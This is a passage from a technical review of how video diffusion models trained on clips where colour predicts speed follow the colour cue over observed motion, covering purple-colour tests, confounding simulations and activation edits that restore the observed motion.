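Even with perfect recordings and several conditioning frames, Physics-IQ could show that a model got the timing wrong, but not that appearance was the reason. Showing this would require pairs of recordings with the same motion and different-looking objects, but the benchmark's two takes of each experiment use the same objects under the same conditions.

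## When a fast object wears the slow colour, what does the model generate?

In the spring experiment, Wang and colleagues gave three Short models the same 64 swings in the conflicting colours, red for the fast masses and blue for the slow ones. In 67 of the 192 generated videos (35%), the mass swung at the speed that training had paired with its colour. Colour therefore often overrides the observed motion, but not always, even in models trained on clips where colour perfectly predicted the speed range.

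The other 125 videos may include compromises and off-family swings as well as correct continuations, so 65% is only an upper limit on how often the models kept the observed motion.

### Changing the colour to purple

Wang and colleagues looked at what happened to the 67 failures when they changed only the colour, to a purple halfway between the training red and blue.

| Model | Observed motion | Followed the conflicting colour | With purple: observed motion | With purple: opposite speed | With purple: compromise | With purple: off-family or invalid |
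|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fast | 10 of 32 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | slow | 16 of 32 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | fast | 16 of 32 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B | slow | 8 of 32 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | fast | 8 of 32 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| C | slow | 9 of 32 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 67 of 192 | 50 | 1 | 12 | 4 |

In 50 of the 67 cases, the purple mass returned to the observed motion. The eight visible frames must therefore have contained enough information for the model to get the speed at least roughly right, and the conflicting colour had prevented it from doing so.

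The comparison starts from failures, so changing the colour could not have increased their number. Its useful result is where the videos ended up. If purple had merely disrupted the output, more of them would have landed in the gap or outside both bands. The comparison doesn't show how many correct continuations purple would spoil.

Purple also restored slow motion more often than fast motion. Of the slow swings that had sped up in blue, 32 of 33 became slow again in purple, but only 18 of the 34 fast swings that had slowed down in red became fast again. Much of this difference comes from Model C, which recovered one of its eight fast swings and produced compromises for five. Purple is the midpoint between red and blue in RGB values, but the models may treat it as slightly red, which would help the slow swings more than the fast ones. Alternatively, fast motion may be harder to generate when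 the mass is not blue.

### Two speeds with little in between

Colour might change the frequency gradually, so that each step from red towards blue makes the mass swing a little faster, or it might switch the output from one trained frequency band to the other.

Only 12 of the 67 purple videos had frequencies in the gap between the trained bands, while 51 landed in one of the bands. If frequency changed gradually with colour, it would rise from about 2.6 radians per second at pure red to 5.8 at pure blue. Purple would give about 4.2 every time, and seven of the 11 colours in the sweep would produce frequencies in the gap. The full sweep shows a similar pattern to the purple videos. Slow swings usually stay slow near the red end and fast swings usually stay fast near the blue end, with a transition around the ambiguous shades whose width varies from model to model.

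This fits the drift towards trained speeds that Kang and colleagues saw in their ball experiments when the training clips left a wide gap between slow and fast.

The compromises still need explaining, because no training clip contained a frequency in the gap. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied a simpler version of this problem in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. They trained a diffusion model on single numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million samples from it. Some samples fell between neighbouring clusters, where there was no training data. The ideal denoising rule changes abruptly between two clusters, pushing a sample towards one or the other. The network had learned a smoother version of this rule, which left some samples in the middle. Either adding training data or moving the clusters further apart reduced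 the number of these samples.

A spring model may likewise have learned a smooth transition where the training data require a sharp one. But the analogy is incomplete, because Aithal and colleagues define interpolation as a weighted average of two real samples. Averaging the pixels of a slow and a fast swing would give two faint masses moving at different rates, whereas a compromise video shows one mass swinging at an intermediate rate. If interpolation is the cause, it must happen in some internal representation of the motion rather than in the pixels.

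### Observed motion can also change the colour

Motion can also change the colour the model generates. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a mass swings slowly in the conditioning frames. If the mass is blue, the model keeps it blue but makes it swing fast. If it is purple, the model keeps it slow but shifts its colour towards red. A purple mass that swings fast in the conditioning frames stays fast and turns bluer.

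Nothing in the conditioning frames suggests that the mass should change colour. A model that only inferred speed from colour would not be expected to alter the purple, and neither would one that continued both the motion and the colour it was given. The models seem to have learned two combinations, slow with red and fast with blue, and to complete whichever one better matches the conditioning frames. A clear colour can therefore determine the speed, while an unclear one can be changed to match it.

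Wang and colleagues measured both changes in the 67 failures. They averaged the change from the conflicting colour to purple within each of the six groups in the table above, which are divided by model and observed motion. The average frequency moved 1.68 to 2.76 radians per second towards the observed motion, and the centres of the two bands are 3.2 radians per second apart. On a scale where red and blue are one unit apart, the average generated colour moved 0.50 to 0.71 units towards the colour paired with the observed motion.

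The input colour moved by half a unit, so a model that simply copied it would also produce a shift of 0.50. Only a shift beyond that is evidence of recolouring, and the group with the smallest shift showed none on average. Recolouring does occur in the examples and in the groups with larger shifts, but these averages do not show that every purple mass turned fully red or blue.

Kang and colleagues used only pure red and pure blue balls, so their ranking of colour above velocity may not hold for less distinct colours.

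### More frames of motion

If the models follow colour because eight frames contain too little information about speed, showing them more of the swing should help. The Long models provide a test because they receive all 65 frames of motion.

More motion made a large difference for slow swings shown in blue. Wang and colleagues searched 4,096 candidates for each of two Long models and found no clear failures, meaning cases in which the red version stayed slow but the blue version switched to the fast band. The Short models with the same random seeds had followed the colour on eight and nine of 32 slow swings. At those rates, 4,096 candidates would have included more than a thousand failures, although the search used a stricter definition, which also required the red version to be correct and the two frequencies to differ by at least 2 radians per second. A slow blue mass could therefore have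 sped up somewhat without counting as a failure.

When fast swings were shown in red, each of the three Long models produced enough clear failures to fill a set of 128 for a later analysis. Because the researchers collected a fixed number, the set does not measure how common these failures are, but it shows that 65 frames of motion do not prevent them.

This asymmetry is surprising because the Long frames show more cycles of a fast swing than of a slow one, which should make fast swings easier to identify. Too little visible motion therefore can't be the only reason these models follow the colour.

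### Differences between identically trained models

Models A, B and C differed by up to about 22 percentage points in their overall physics-follow rates, and they also erred in different directions. Model A followed the colour more often on slow swings (16 of 32) than on fast ones (10 of 32), whereas model B did the opposite (8 slow, 16 fast). Both were tested on the same swings, so these differences come from the models.

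Wang and colleagues repeated the colour sweep with 15 independently trained Short models and found the same general pattern. The models tended to preserve the observed motion when the colour was close to the one paired with it, with a transition around purple. How often they generated an intermediate speed varied considerably between models, so one model's results are a poor guide to how often another will make a particular error.

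Other kinds of model also vary between runs when their training data support two rules. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) trained language models on sentences that fitted both a rule based on word order and a rule based on grammatical structure. With a mixed training set and 50 random seeds, some runs never settled on consistent behaviour, while the rest scored close to either 100% or 0% on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. The spring models look more like the unsettled runs. They followed the colour on 26, 24 and 17 of the 64 conflict inputs, so none followed it consistently.

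The difficulty of the correct rule may affect how much the seed matters. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) trained small diffusion transformers on data that obeyed a parity rule, which depends on whether a count is odd or even. When the rule covered groups of four items, runs learned it at similar times. With groups of six, outcomes diverged. In one setting, two of three runs learned the rule after about 100,000 steps, while the third fell short and memorised more of its training data. The Short spring task may be near a similar limit, since slow and fast motion are sometimes hard to tell apart in eight frames. If so, Long models should vary less between runs.

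Even 15 runs could miss unusual behaviour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained 512 agents (programs that learn by trial and error) to reach a white line, changing only the random seed between runs. Given a choice between a white gem and a yellow line, just one of the highly capable agents strongly preferred the gem. If one in 512 spring models were similarly unusual, a sample of 15 would include such a model only about 3% of the time.

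### Longer training and pretraining

Longer training helped the spring models slightly, raising their mean physics-follow rate from 52% after 5,000 updates to 60% after 100,000. The training clips contained no conflicts between colour and motion, so the gain did not come from practice on them. The models may have become better at inferring motion from the frames, which would make them rely less on colour.

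Most of the early errors persisted, however. Wang and colleagues followed a set of failures from the 5,000-update models through later training, which eventually corrected 157 and left 953 uncorrected. Because the set contained only clear failures, these figures show how many errors persisted but not the overall error rate.

Starting from a pretrained generator did not prevent the shortcut either. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan directly on the colour-biased spring clips. After 10,000 updates, they tested it on 128 conflict inputs. It followed the colour in 75 and the observed motion in only 12, with 36 compromises and five off-family videos. It followed the colour at a higher rate than the three smaller models, but the test swings and training schedules differed, so the comparison does not show that pretraining makes the problem worse.

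### A pendulum and a falling mass

The pendulum results were similar to the spring results. Wang and colleagues trained one Short and one Long model on pendulums whose colour correlated with their frequency, then tested both on the same 11 colours. All 2,816 generated videos were valid under the looser tracking rules. The models again favoured the frequency that training had paired with each pure colour, but the observed motion had more influence when the colour was intermediate. The generated colour also varied with the generated speed.

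Wang and colleagues identified 38 slow swings and 38 fast ones on which both the Short and the Long pendulum models switched to the colour's speed. Seeing more motion therefore does not always protect slow swings from this error, even though they were nearly immune to it in the Long spring models.

Free fall, where red was paired with weak gravity and blue with strong gravity, is the exception. Wang and colleagues generated 704 videos from 64 falls in 11 colours, giving the model 32 visible frames each time. Changing the colour shifted the fitted gravity, but not into the other colour's range.

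Some of these shifts were large enough to count as errors. In 128 pairs, the aligned version was accurate to within 0.002 and the conflict version was off by at least that much. An error of 0.002 is about 14% of a typical value in the weak range and 4% of one in the strong range. The gap between the ranges is 0.020, ten times that error. Colour therefore biases the motion of the falling mass slightly, whereas in the spring and the pendulum it can replace one kind of motion with another.

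The exception shows that a perfect match between colour and motion in training is not enough to make the model follow colour over motion, so the match alone cannot explain the spring results. The free-fall clips had the same kind of match, but the observed motion still determined which range the model generated.

The experiments differ in several ways, so it is harder to say what protected the falling mass. The free-fall model was wider than the spring models and trained for 100,000 updates, twice as many as in most of the spring tests. It also saw four times as many frames of motion as the Short models. But spring models still made clear errors after 100,000 updates, and so did Long spring models with 65 visible frames, so neither longer training nor more motion seems sufficient by itself.

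The starting conditions may matter more. Every falling mass started from the same state, at rest, so its position at any later moment was enough to determine the gravity. A mass on a spring could start at any point in its swing, and the size of the swing varied, so the model had to infer the starting point and swing size as well as the frequency. This remains a conjecture because the comparison includes only one free-fall model. Training a spring model on swings of equal size that all start from the same turning point would test it. If the starting conditions are what matter, colour should then shift the frequency slightly without switching it to the other band.

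## Why does the cue win in some conditions and not in others?

Even when colour and motion match perfectly, other factors must help determine which rule a model learns. The most systematic evidence on these factors comes from *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, whose models predict sound from video.

### Why the training loss cannot separate the rules

The study describes each clip with three variables. The event e, such as a direction of motion, determines the kind of sound. The scene s, such as the distance to the source, sets the loudness. The appearance n affects only the picture. μ(e, s) is the average sound of an event in a given scene, and R(f) is the average squared error of a predictor f.

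The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that appearance adds no information about the sound once the event and scene are known. The second is that the video shows enough to identify both the event and the appearance, so a predictor could use either.

Suppose that in training every event has its own colour, so that n = π(e) for a one-to-one function π. The colour then identifies the event, and two predictors are available:

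causal rule: f\*(video, s) = μ(e, s)

shortcut rule: f_sc(video, s) = μ(π⁻¹(n), s)

Proposition 1 compares them on the training data and on test data whose colours are independent of the events:

R_train(f_sc) = R_train(f\*)

R_test(f_sc) − R_test(f\*) = E ‖μ(e′, s) − μ(e, s)‖² > 0

Here e′ = π⁻¹(n) is the event paired with the test clip's colour during training. The difference is positive as long as different events sound different.

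The proof splits the error of any predictor into two parts:

R(f) = E ‖f − μ(e, s)‖² + noise.

The noise is the variation in sound that the event and scene do not explain, and it is the same for every predictor. In training, π⁻¹(n) equals e on every clip, so the causal rule and the shortcut give identical outputs. Both make the first part of the error zero, which is the best any predictor can do. On the test data, the causal rule still makes that part zero, but the shortcut produces the sound of e′. Subtracting the causal rule's error from the shortcut's cancels the noise and leaves the distance between the sounds of e and e′.

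Widening the plainly trained model from 2,700 to 1.1 million parameters did not reduce its error on decoupled data, which stayed between 0.17 and 0.18.

To apply the proposition to the spring, let e be the frequency band, slow or fast, and let s be the other details of the swing. The second assumption is then doubtful for the Short clips, because eight frames are sometimes barely enough to tell a slow swing from a fast one. In those clips, colour adds information that the visible motion lacks, so a rule that uses colour has a lower training loss than one that ignores it. In the Long clips, which have 65 visible frames, the two rules come much closer to having equal training loss.

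### How many exceptions break the tie

The study varies confounding strength in a simulation where each "video" is a list of 32 numbers rather than images. The numbers combine a code for one of eight events, a code for one of eight appearances, and noise. The study deliberately makes the event code 0.6 times as strong as the appearance code so that the shortcut is easier to learn. With probability ρ, the confounding strength, the simulator matches the appearance to the event. Otherwise it picks the appearance at random.

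| Confounding strength ρ | Error on data like the training data | Error on decoupled data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0012 | 0.0013 |
| 0.80 | 0.0012 | 0.0017 |
| 0.95 | 0.0011 | 0.0026 |
| 1.00 | 0.0010 | 0.1816 |

The error on decoupled data only doubles between 0.50 and 0.95, then rises 70-fold between 0.95 and 1.00. At 0.95, one training example in 20 has a randomly chosen appearance, as in the test data. A model that relied entirely on appearance would therefore have a training error of about 5% of its test error, or 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009. This is roughly eight times the error the model actually reached, so training can still lower the loss by making the model use the event. At 1.00, using the event would not lower the loss.

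These exceptions were a small share of the training data, but at 0.95 the model still saw about 34,000 mismatched examples over 3,000 steps of 256 examples each. A smaller share of exceptions was not enough when training was shorter. At a strength of 0.99, the decoupled error was 0.052 after 400 steps, 0.022 after 1,500 and 0.0015 after 6,000. At 1.00, longer training raised the error from 0.105 to 0.132.

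The spring models' physics-follow rate, by contrast, rose slightly with longer training, so entrenchment isn't a general consequence of a perfect match.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the spring models' use of colour. When the study used two appearances instead of eight, the decoupled error at perfect confounding fell from 0.13 to 0.003. Each appearance then covered four events, so the model had to identify the event to predict the sound, and appearance added little once it had. In the spring clips, red likewise covers a range of slow rates, which should have encouraged those models to rely on the motion. Perhaps a rough estimate of the swing, corrected by the colour, was enough to give a low loss.

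### Would exceptions work in a video generator?

No one seems to have published an experiment that adds a small share of fast red objects to a video generator's training clips and measures the effect. Wang and colleagues trained only on perfect pairings, as did Kang and colleagues in their colour and velocity test.

The closest evidence concerns a different kind of cue. In *Unifying Video Tasks via Spatiotemporal Analogy*, Kao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a five-billion-parameter version of Wan to imitate an example. The model receives a new input and a pair of videos demonstrating a task, such as turning a depth map into a map of optical flow (the movement of each point in the picture). It must then generate the matching output for the new input.

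In the training data, whenever the input included an ordinary colour frame repeated as a frozen video, the correct output was a colour video, and the model learned this association. Given an example of converting depth to flow, it produced flow correctly when the colour frame was missing or appeared only once. When the frame was repeated, the model generated the colour video instead, and its output had a correlation of 0.85 with the original footage.

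Kao and colleagues then added examples of an unrelated task in which the frozen video did not lead to a colour video. These made up 1.1% of the original data, and the researchers sampled them ten times as often as their share would imply. After 750 more training steps, the correlation fell to 0.04. The added examples contained neither depth maps nor flow maps, so the benefit extended to tasks they did not cover. In the sound experiments, by contrast, the shortcut persisted for events that never appeared with a mismatched colour.

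This makes it plausible that fast red clips would help a spring model, but the layout of an input is very different from the colour of a moving object. The size of the dataset may matter too. If the 2,048 spring clips had a confounding strength of 0.95, about 51 of them would show a mass in the wrong colour. The model would train on each of these hundreds of times, and with 488 million parameters it might memorise them while still using the shortcut for all the other clips. The sound model was trained on examples from a simulator, so it had much less opportunity to memorise them.

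Exceptions would also do less for clips with ambiguous motion. Suppose a share q of red masses are slow, slow and fast swings are equally common overall, and the conditioning frames are L times as likely under fast motion as under slow. For a red mass, the odds that the motion is fast are

L × (1 − q) / q.

If 5% of red masses are fast, the frames must be more than 19 times as likely for a fast mass as for a slow one before fast becomes the better guess. Long clips should easily pass this threshold, but some Short clips would not, so even an ideal predictor would follow the colour on some conflict inputs.

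The kind of exception may matter as well as the number. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) studied an image classifier that had learned to rely on a small patch. Adding the patch changed its prediction on 33.5% of test images. Further training on images that contradicted the patch cut this to about 10%, a clearly larger reduction than comparable images without the patch produced. By analogy, fast red masses might correct a spring model more efficiently than grey ones, but nobody has compared them.

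Adding more training examples that break the shortcut does not always help a model learn the correct rule. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), small transformers had to predict whether the sum of a list of numbers was odd or even, and could use the parity of the largest number as a shortcut. Two-layer models learned the correct rule in 77% of runs when the shortcut was right 90% of the time, but in none when it was right only half the time and therefore useless. Single-layer models showed the opposite trend. The study suggests that fully learning the shortcut may sometimes be a step towards the correct rule. This effect probably matters less for simple motion, because parity is notoriously hard for networks to learn, whereas Kang and colleagues' models predicted speed accurately when all the balls were red.

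### How hard the motion is to read

Even with perfect confounding, the shortcut largely disappears if the true cause is easy enough to read. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* varied the strength of the event code from 0.2 to 4 while holding the appearance code at 1. The model's error on data like its training data stayed at 0.0010 throughout. Its error on decoupled data, where the two codes no longer match, fell from 0.2632 to 0.0027, or from 263 times the error on matched data to 2.7 times. The decline was smooth, and most of it occurred between strengths of 0.8 and 2.

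The event was detectable even at the weakest setting, since the same kind of model stayed accurate when its training also penalised responses to appearance. The settings differed in how readily models learned to detect it with ordinary training.

A linear model with two inputs reproduces this pattern in outline. Let the correct answer be +1 for fast and −1 for slow, and let the prediction be

w₁·a·c + w₂·b·m,

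where c and m are +1 or −1 according to the colour and the motion, a and b are the strengths of the two signals, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights that the model learns. In training, c always equals m. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. If both start at zero, they grow in the ratio a to b, and when the prediction is correct, colour contributes

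a² / (a² + b²)

of the output and motion contributes the rest. On a conflict input the contributions have opposite signs, so the larger one wins. With a = 1, colour's share is 96% when b is 0.2, 74% when b is 0.6, 50% when b is 1 and 6% when b is 4.

The same linear model shows why a few exceptions can be enough, given time. If colour and motion conflict in a small share ε of the training clips, the model can fit every clip only by ignoring colour. But once it fits the ordinary clips, only the exceptions reduce the colour weight, so the time needed to unlearn the shortcut is roughly proportional to 1/ε. Without exceptions, the model never unlearns it. Deep networks are not linear, so these formulas illustrate the effect rather than predict how video generators will behave.

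The study repeated the comparison with moving images. A handwritten digit travelled in one of eight directions from a random starting point, and its colour matched its direction during training. The model had to predict a sound determined by the direction. When colour was decoupled from direction, the model scored 1.00 on clips with long movements and no visual noise, but 0.21 on clips with short movements and noisy frames, where guessing would give 0.125. The model trained with the extra penalty scored 0.995 on these harder clips, so they still contained enough information to predict the sound.

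The easy and hard versions differ in both distance and noise, so the test does not separate their effects. Distance alone does not reliably predict whether the cue wins. The coloured blob described earlier moved farther than the easy digit (1.1 units against 0.85, apparently on the same scale), yet its model scored only 0.52 on decoupled colours. This may be because a blurred blob is harder to locate than a sharp-edged digit.

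The closest test of this condition in video generators compares the Short and Long spring models. More visible motion helped, but red still slowed down some fast swings.

### What gives colour its advantage?

One candidate is the ease of reading colour from a single frame. In the Short spring clips, the eight visible frames fill only two time slices of the latent. Either slice shows the colour, but the model may need both to work out the rate of swing. (Each slice combines four frames, so even one can contain some information about motion.)

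This cannot be the whole explanation, because shape is also visible in a single frame, yet velocity won against shape in Kang and colleagues' experiments. In another test in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, the event was an arrangement of blobs that was fully visible in every frame. The model still relied on colour, and decoupling colour from the event raised the error about 100-fold. A direct test in a video generator would replace colour with a cue that, like motion, takes several frames to read, such as a flicker, but no such test seems to exist.

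Colour also affects many pixels. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, put a related idea into mathematical form. If G is the process that draws an image from a list of attributes z, the "concept signal" of attribute i is

σᵢ = |∂G/∂zᵢ|,

the amount by which the image changes when the attribute changes. They trained image diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. Increasing the contrast between red and blue made the models learn colour faster, and increasing the difference in size made them learn size faster.

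Early in training, the image models got the attribute with the stronger signal right, while the other still matched one of the training combinations. This resembles a slow blue ball that stays blue but speeds up. With more training, the image models learned the new combination. Their training data partly separated the attributes, because red circles came in both sizes. An equivalent spring experiment would train on slow red, fast red and fast blue masses, then test on slow blue ones.

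A rough estimate of pixel error suggests that colour has little advantage in the spring clips. A mass in the wrong colour creates errors across its whole area, while one in the wrong place creates errors both where it is and where it should be. However, the mass's positions in a slow swing and a fast one often overlap, which reduces the second kind of error. For a swing of typical size, the two mistakes produce about the same squared pixel error. The training loss applies to latents rather than pixels, so this is only a guide, but a near balance would fit the mixed results, in which colour sometimes changed the speed and motion sometimes changed the colour.

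Kang and colleagues replaced squares with rings, which disrupted the video generator's preference for colour over shape. This is the only direct evidence about pixel area in a video generator. They did not vary the contrast between colours or the size of the balls in the colour and velocity test.

A third possibility is that networks learn simple features first and then gain little from learning harder ones that predict the same thing. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) develops this account theoretically using the neural tangent kernel, which describes how each training step changes a network's outputs. The kernel's top eigenfunctions are the patterns that gradient descent fits fastest, and the paper equates shortcuts with these patterns. It also reports that an image classifier learned a shortcut more easily as the shortcut's correlation with the correct label increased.

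Models do not always learn colour first, though. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) shows that changing the contrast between red and blue can reverse the order in which an image diffusion model masters colour and size on new combinations. If video generators work the same way, training a spring model on red and slightly orange masses should weaken the shortcut. Wang and colleagues' colour sweep does not test this, because it changes the colour only after training.

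Which combinations are in the training data may matter as much as the order of learning. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) found that image diffusion models learn their training combinations first, then new ones that differ from them in a single attribute. A fast red mass differs in one attribute from each of the two trained combinations, so this finding suggests it should be among the easiest new cases. But *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that accuracy on new combinations fell as training left out more of them, and argued that earlier successes with single objects had relied on dense coverage. The spring clips leave out two of the four combinations, and the remaining two share neither a colour nor a speed band.

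No published study has tracked whether a video generator learns colour before speed. Wang and colleagues' earliest reported measurement, after 5,000 updates, was a mean physics-follow rate close to 50%. A model that follows colour alone would produce about that rate, but so would one that chooses a speed at random. Scoring the conflict endpoints separately during the first few thousand updates would distinguish the two.

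## Does the model still have the correct motion when it follows the colour?

When a spring model continues a fast red mass as a slow one, the model may not have computed the fast rate from the conditioning frames. Alternatively, its activations (the numbers that pass from block to block) may contain the fast rate while the colour determines the output. The finished video looks the same in both cases.

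Wang and colleagues argue for the second explanation, that the models learned the correct motion but failed to use it. To support this, they edited the activations during generation and checked whether the mass then swung at the observed speed. They call an edit's ability to change the motion in the finished video "causal writability".

### Borrowing activations from a successful run

The basic edit needs an aligned input that the model continued correctly and the matching conflict input, on which it followed the colour. For a fast swing, the procedure is:

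1. Run the model on the blue (aligned) input and record the activations of the observed-frame tokens after a chosen block. Call them h_A.
2. Do the same with the red (conflict) input to get h_C.
3. Subtract to get the edit, d = h_A − h_C.
4. Run the red input again and add d to the observed-frame tokens after the same block, leaving the future-frame tokens alone. Let the remaining blocks run normally, and repeat this at each of the 20 generation steps.
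5. Decode the video and fit the frequency of the swing.

The recovery R measures how far the edit moved the frequency from the shortcut value towards the aligned one:

R = (ω_edit − ω_C) / (ω_A − ω_C).

Suppose the red mass swings at 2.6 radians per second without the edit and 5.5 with it, while the blue mass swings at 5.8 without the edit. Then R = (5.5 − 2.6) / (5.8 − 2.6) ≈ 0.91. An R of 0 means the edit did nothing, and an R above 1 means it overshot.

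Wang and colleagues count a valid video as near-full recovery if R is between 0.75 and 1.25. In this example, that range covers frequencies from 5.0 to 6.6, which is slightly wider than the trained fast band, so an edit can meet the criterion and still produce a compromise.

They tested the edit on three Short models, inserting it after block 3, 6 or 4 (counting from zero), depending on the model. The edit achieved near-full recovery in 92.4% of held-out cases.

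This rate alone is weak evidence of what the conflict run contained. An edit before the first block replaces the red mass in the conditioning frames with a blue one, so it must reproduce the aligned video. An edit a few blocks later still substitutes the internal state of a run that produced the correct motion.

### Four coordinates and a formula

The full edit changes about 1.25 million numbers, 1,152 for each of the 1,088 observed-frame tokens. To find out how many of these changes matter, Wang and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that account for most of a set of vectors. They took the four leading directions from one set of edits and kept only the components of each held-out edit along those four. The reduced edits still gave near-full recovery in 87.8% of cases.

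The four coordinates vary smoothly with the point that the mass has reached in its swing when the conditioning frames end. This suggested a way to build an edit without an aligned run. If x and v are the displacement and velocity in the last observed frame and ω is the true frequency, the phase of the swing is

θ = atan2(−v/ω, x),

the angle whose cosine is proportional to x and whose sine is proportional to −v/ω. A "controller" then predicts the four coordinates as

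ẑ⁽ʳ⁾ = β₀⁽ʳ⁾ + β_c⁽ʳ⁾ cos θ + β_s⁽ʳ⁾ sin θ,

where r is the requested motion, fast or slow, and each β is a list of four numbers fitted on separate swings. A mass at its right-hand turning point has θ = 0, which gives β₀ + β_c. A mass crossing the centre from right to left has θ = 90°, which gives β₀ + β_s. The size of the swing cancels out. Multiplying each of the four directions by its coordinate and adding them up gives the edit.

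With only 24 fitted numbers beyond the four directions themselves, the controller achieved near-full recovery in 85.9% of held-out cases.

The dependence on phase matters. Wang and colleagues compared the controller with an average edit, which keeps all 1.25 million numbers but is the same for every swing with the same requested motion. They did this on 15 Short models with 128 held-out swings each:

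| Edit | Near-full recovery | Frequency in the observed band |
|---|---|---|
| Average edit for the requested motion | 58.2% | 47.6% |
| Controller | 81.7% | 68.9% |
| Full edit from the matching aligned run | 90.2% | 75.3% |

A fixed push towards "fast" or "slow" works about half the time, and adjusting it to the mass's position and velocity accounts for most of the remaining gain.

The method also worked in the other two systems. The controller achieved near-full recovery on 63 of 64 held-out pendulum swings, although six of the 64 videos were compromises. For the falling mass, two coordinates were enough, and the formula used only the target gravity. It brought the fitted gravity to within 0.002 of the correct value in 61 of 64 cases.

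### Edits that transfer between models

Wang and colleagues found that the controller's edits could be translated between the three Short models, even though the models kept the observed motion at quite different rates in the colour sweep. For each pair of models, they fitted a map that can only rotate, reflect and rescale the four coordinates, then tested it on new swings. The median recovery was between 0.94 and 0.99 in all six combinations of source and target model.

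The match is specific to each swing, not just to its direction. The map explained at least 95% of the variation in the target model's coordinates, but only 7% to 15% on average when the researchers shuffled the swings within each direction.

They suggest that the models share a physical solution and differ in how later computation uses it. The transfer does show that the models share a geometry, but that geometry need not represent a correct answer that the model has ignored. All three models learned from the same kind of clips, in which colour selects a band and phase determines where the continuation starts, so each model would need to represent both even if it relied on the shortcut.

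### Where the edit stops working

Wang and colleagues inserted the full edit at 31 sites, one before the first block and one after each of the 30 blocks, to see how deep in the network an edit can still change the motion. Edits at early sites changed the speed, but the effect disappeared over a narrow range of blocks. Wang and colleagues call this loss of control "commitment".

A plausible reason is that by then the future-frame tokens have collected enough information through attention to produce a slow swing, so changing the observed-frame tokens comes too late.

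More visible motion delays commitment. For fast swings shown in red, the last block after which at least 75% of edits achieved near-full recovery was:

| Model | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 16 |
| B | 6 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 10 |

The Short and Long models were tested on different swings, and the size of the delay varies greatly. The pendulum comparison is cleaner because both models received the same swings. With the longer history, the edit remained effective at about eight more sites for fast swings and 10.5 more for slow ones. In free fall, however, the edit lost much of its effect after block 1, even with 32 visible frames. The version of Wan trained directly on the biased spring clips committed between blocks 12 and 13 on a set of 17 slow swings, but the order of training can move this boundary.

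"Commitment" refers to a depth within a single pass through the blocks. It does not mean that the outcome is fixed from then on, because each of the 20 generation steps makes a new pass through all the blocks. The term also applies only to an edit of a given kind and strength.

Wang and colleagues found that writability early in training predicts which errors later training will correct. After 5,000 updates, they counted the sites at which each error was writable. The 157 errors that training later corrected were writable at 3.79 more sites on average than the 953 that persisted (95% confidence interval 1.57 to 6.53). The gap remained under six definitions of writability and after controlling for error size and the state of the mass in the last observed frame.

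The prediction is useful, but it could be true even if the model has no stored copy of the correct motion. If colour and motion have nearly equal influence on some swings, a small edit or a little more training could change the outcome.

The remaining errors also became harder to edit. Their average number of writable sites fell from 10.88 after 5,000 updates to 9.55 after 100,000. Among the 886 errors that persisted throughout, the average fell by only 0.62 sites, so part of the overall decline probably reflects a change in which errors remained.

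### The route through attention

To test how the edit reaches the future frames, Wang and colleagues started with a successful full edit and restored parts of the attention step to their values in the unedited conflict run. Restoring the queries barely changed the result, but restoring the observed-frame keys and values together removed the recovery in all three models and both directions.

Future-frame tokens can get information from the edited tokens only through keys and values, so the importance of keys and values follows largely from the architecture. The finding that queries hardly matter is more informative, because it means the future-frame tokens can pick up the new motion using nearly the same queries that retrieved the shortcut.

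Each attention step has nine heads, which compute separate queries, keys and values. In Model A, the keys of one head carried most of the effect, while in Model B the effect was spread across keys and values. In Model C, intervening on the values of a single head was most effective.

Wang and colleagues then amplified the change in that head of Model C. If V_C is the head's value in the conflict run and V_M its value after the controller's edit, they replaced it with

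V_C + λ(V_M − V_C),

where λ is the gain. They tested 48 failures in which a fast red mass had slowed down. At a gain of 8, 27 of them (56.3%) returned to the observed band. At 16, every video was still valid, but most were off-family.

Restoring just over half of the failures may seem modest, but the full edit did no better on the same 48:

| Edit | Observed band | Compromise | Off-family | Median R |
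|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full edit | 24 | 19 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Four coordinates | 20 | 20 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Controller | 21 | 20 | 7 | 0.99 |
| Single head, gain 8 | 27 | 10 | 11 | 1.09 |

None of the edited videos followed the shortcut. The table also shows that R can be a lenient measure, since the full edit had a median recovery of 1.00 but only half of its videos were in the correct band.

Amplifying the head during the late generation steps, or during all of them, restored the motion. Amplifying it only during the early steps changed the internal activations but not the finished motion.

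Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that the signal for the correct motion remains present after commitment but is too weak to control the video. To measure that signal, they make an edit at an earlier block, where editing still works, and track how much of the resulting change remains in the future-frame tokens. The change stays measurable to the last block. However, they inserted this motion signal themselves, and an unedited conflict run might not contain one.

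### Does a successful edit reveal stored motion?

The two inputs in each pair differ only in colour, so the difference between their activations begins as a colour difference. A much simpler possible explanation of the recovery is therefore that the edit makes the model treat the red mass as blue, and the colour shortcut then produces fast motion.

A model that follows the mixed rule described earlier takes the phase of the swing from the frames but chooses between slow and fast by colour. Replacing its red activations with blue ones would produce fast motion and an R of about 1, even though the model never used the observed rate. The effect of such edits could also depend on phase and disappear at some depth.

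The edited videos are consistent with this explanation. Edits that turn slow motion into fast also shift the mass's colour towards blue. In free fall, all 64 controller edits moved the colour towards the one paired with the target gravity. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their edits follow the pairings of appearance and motion from training.

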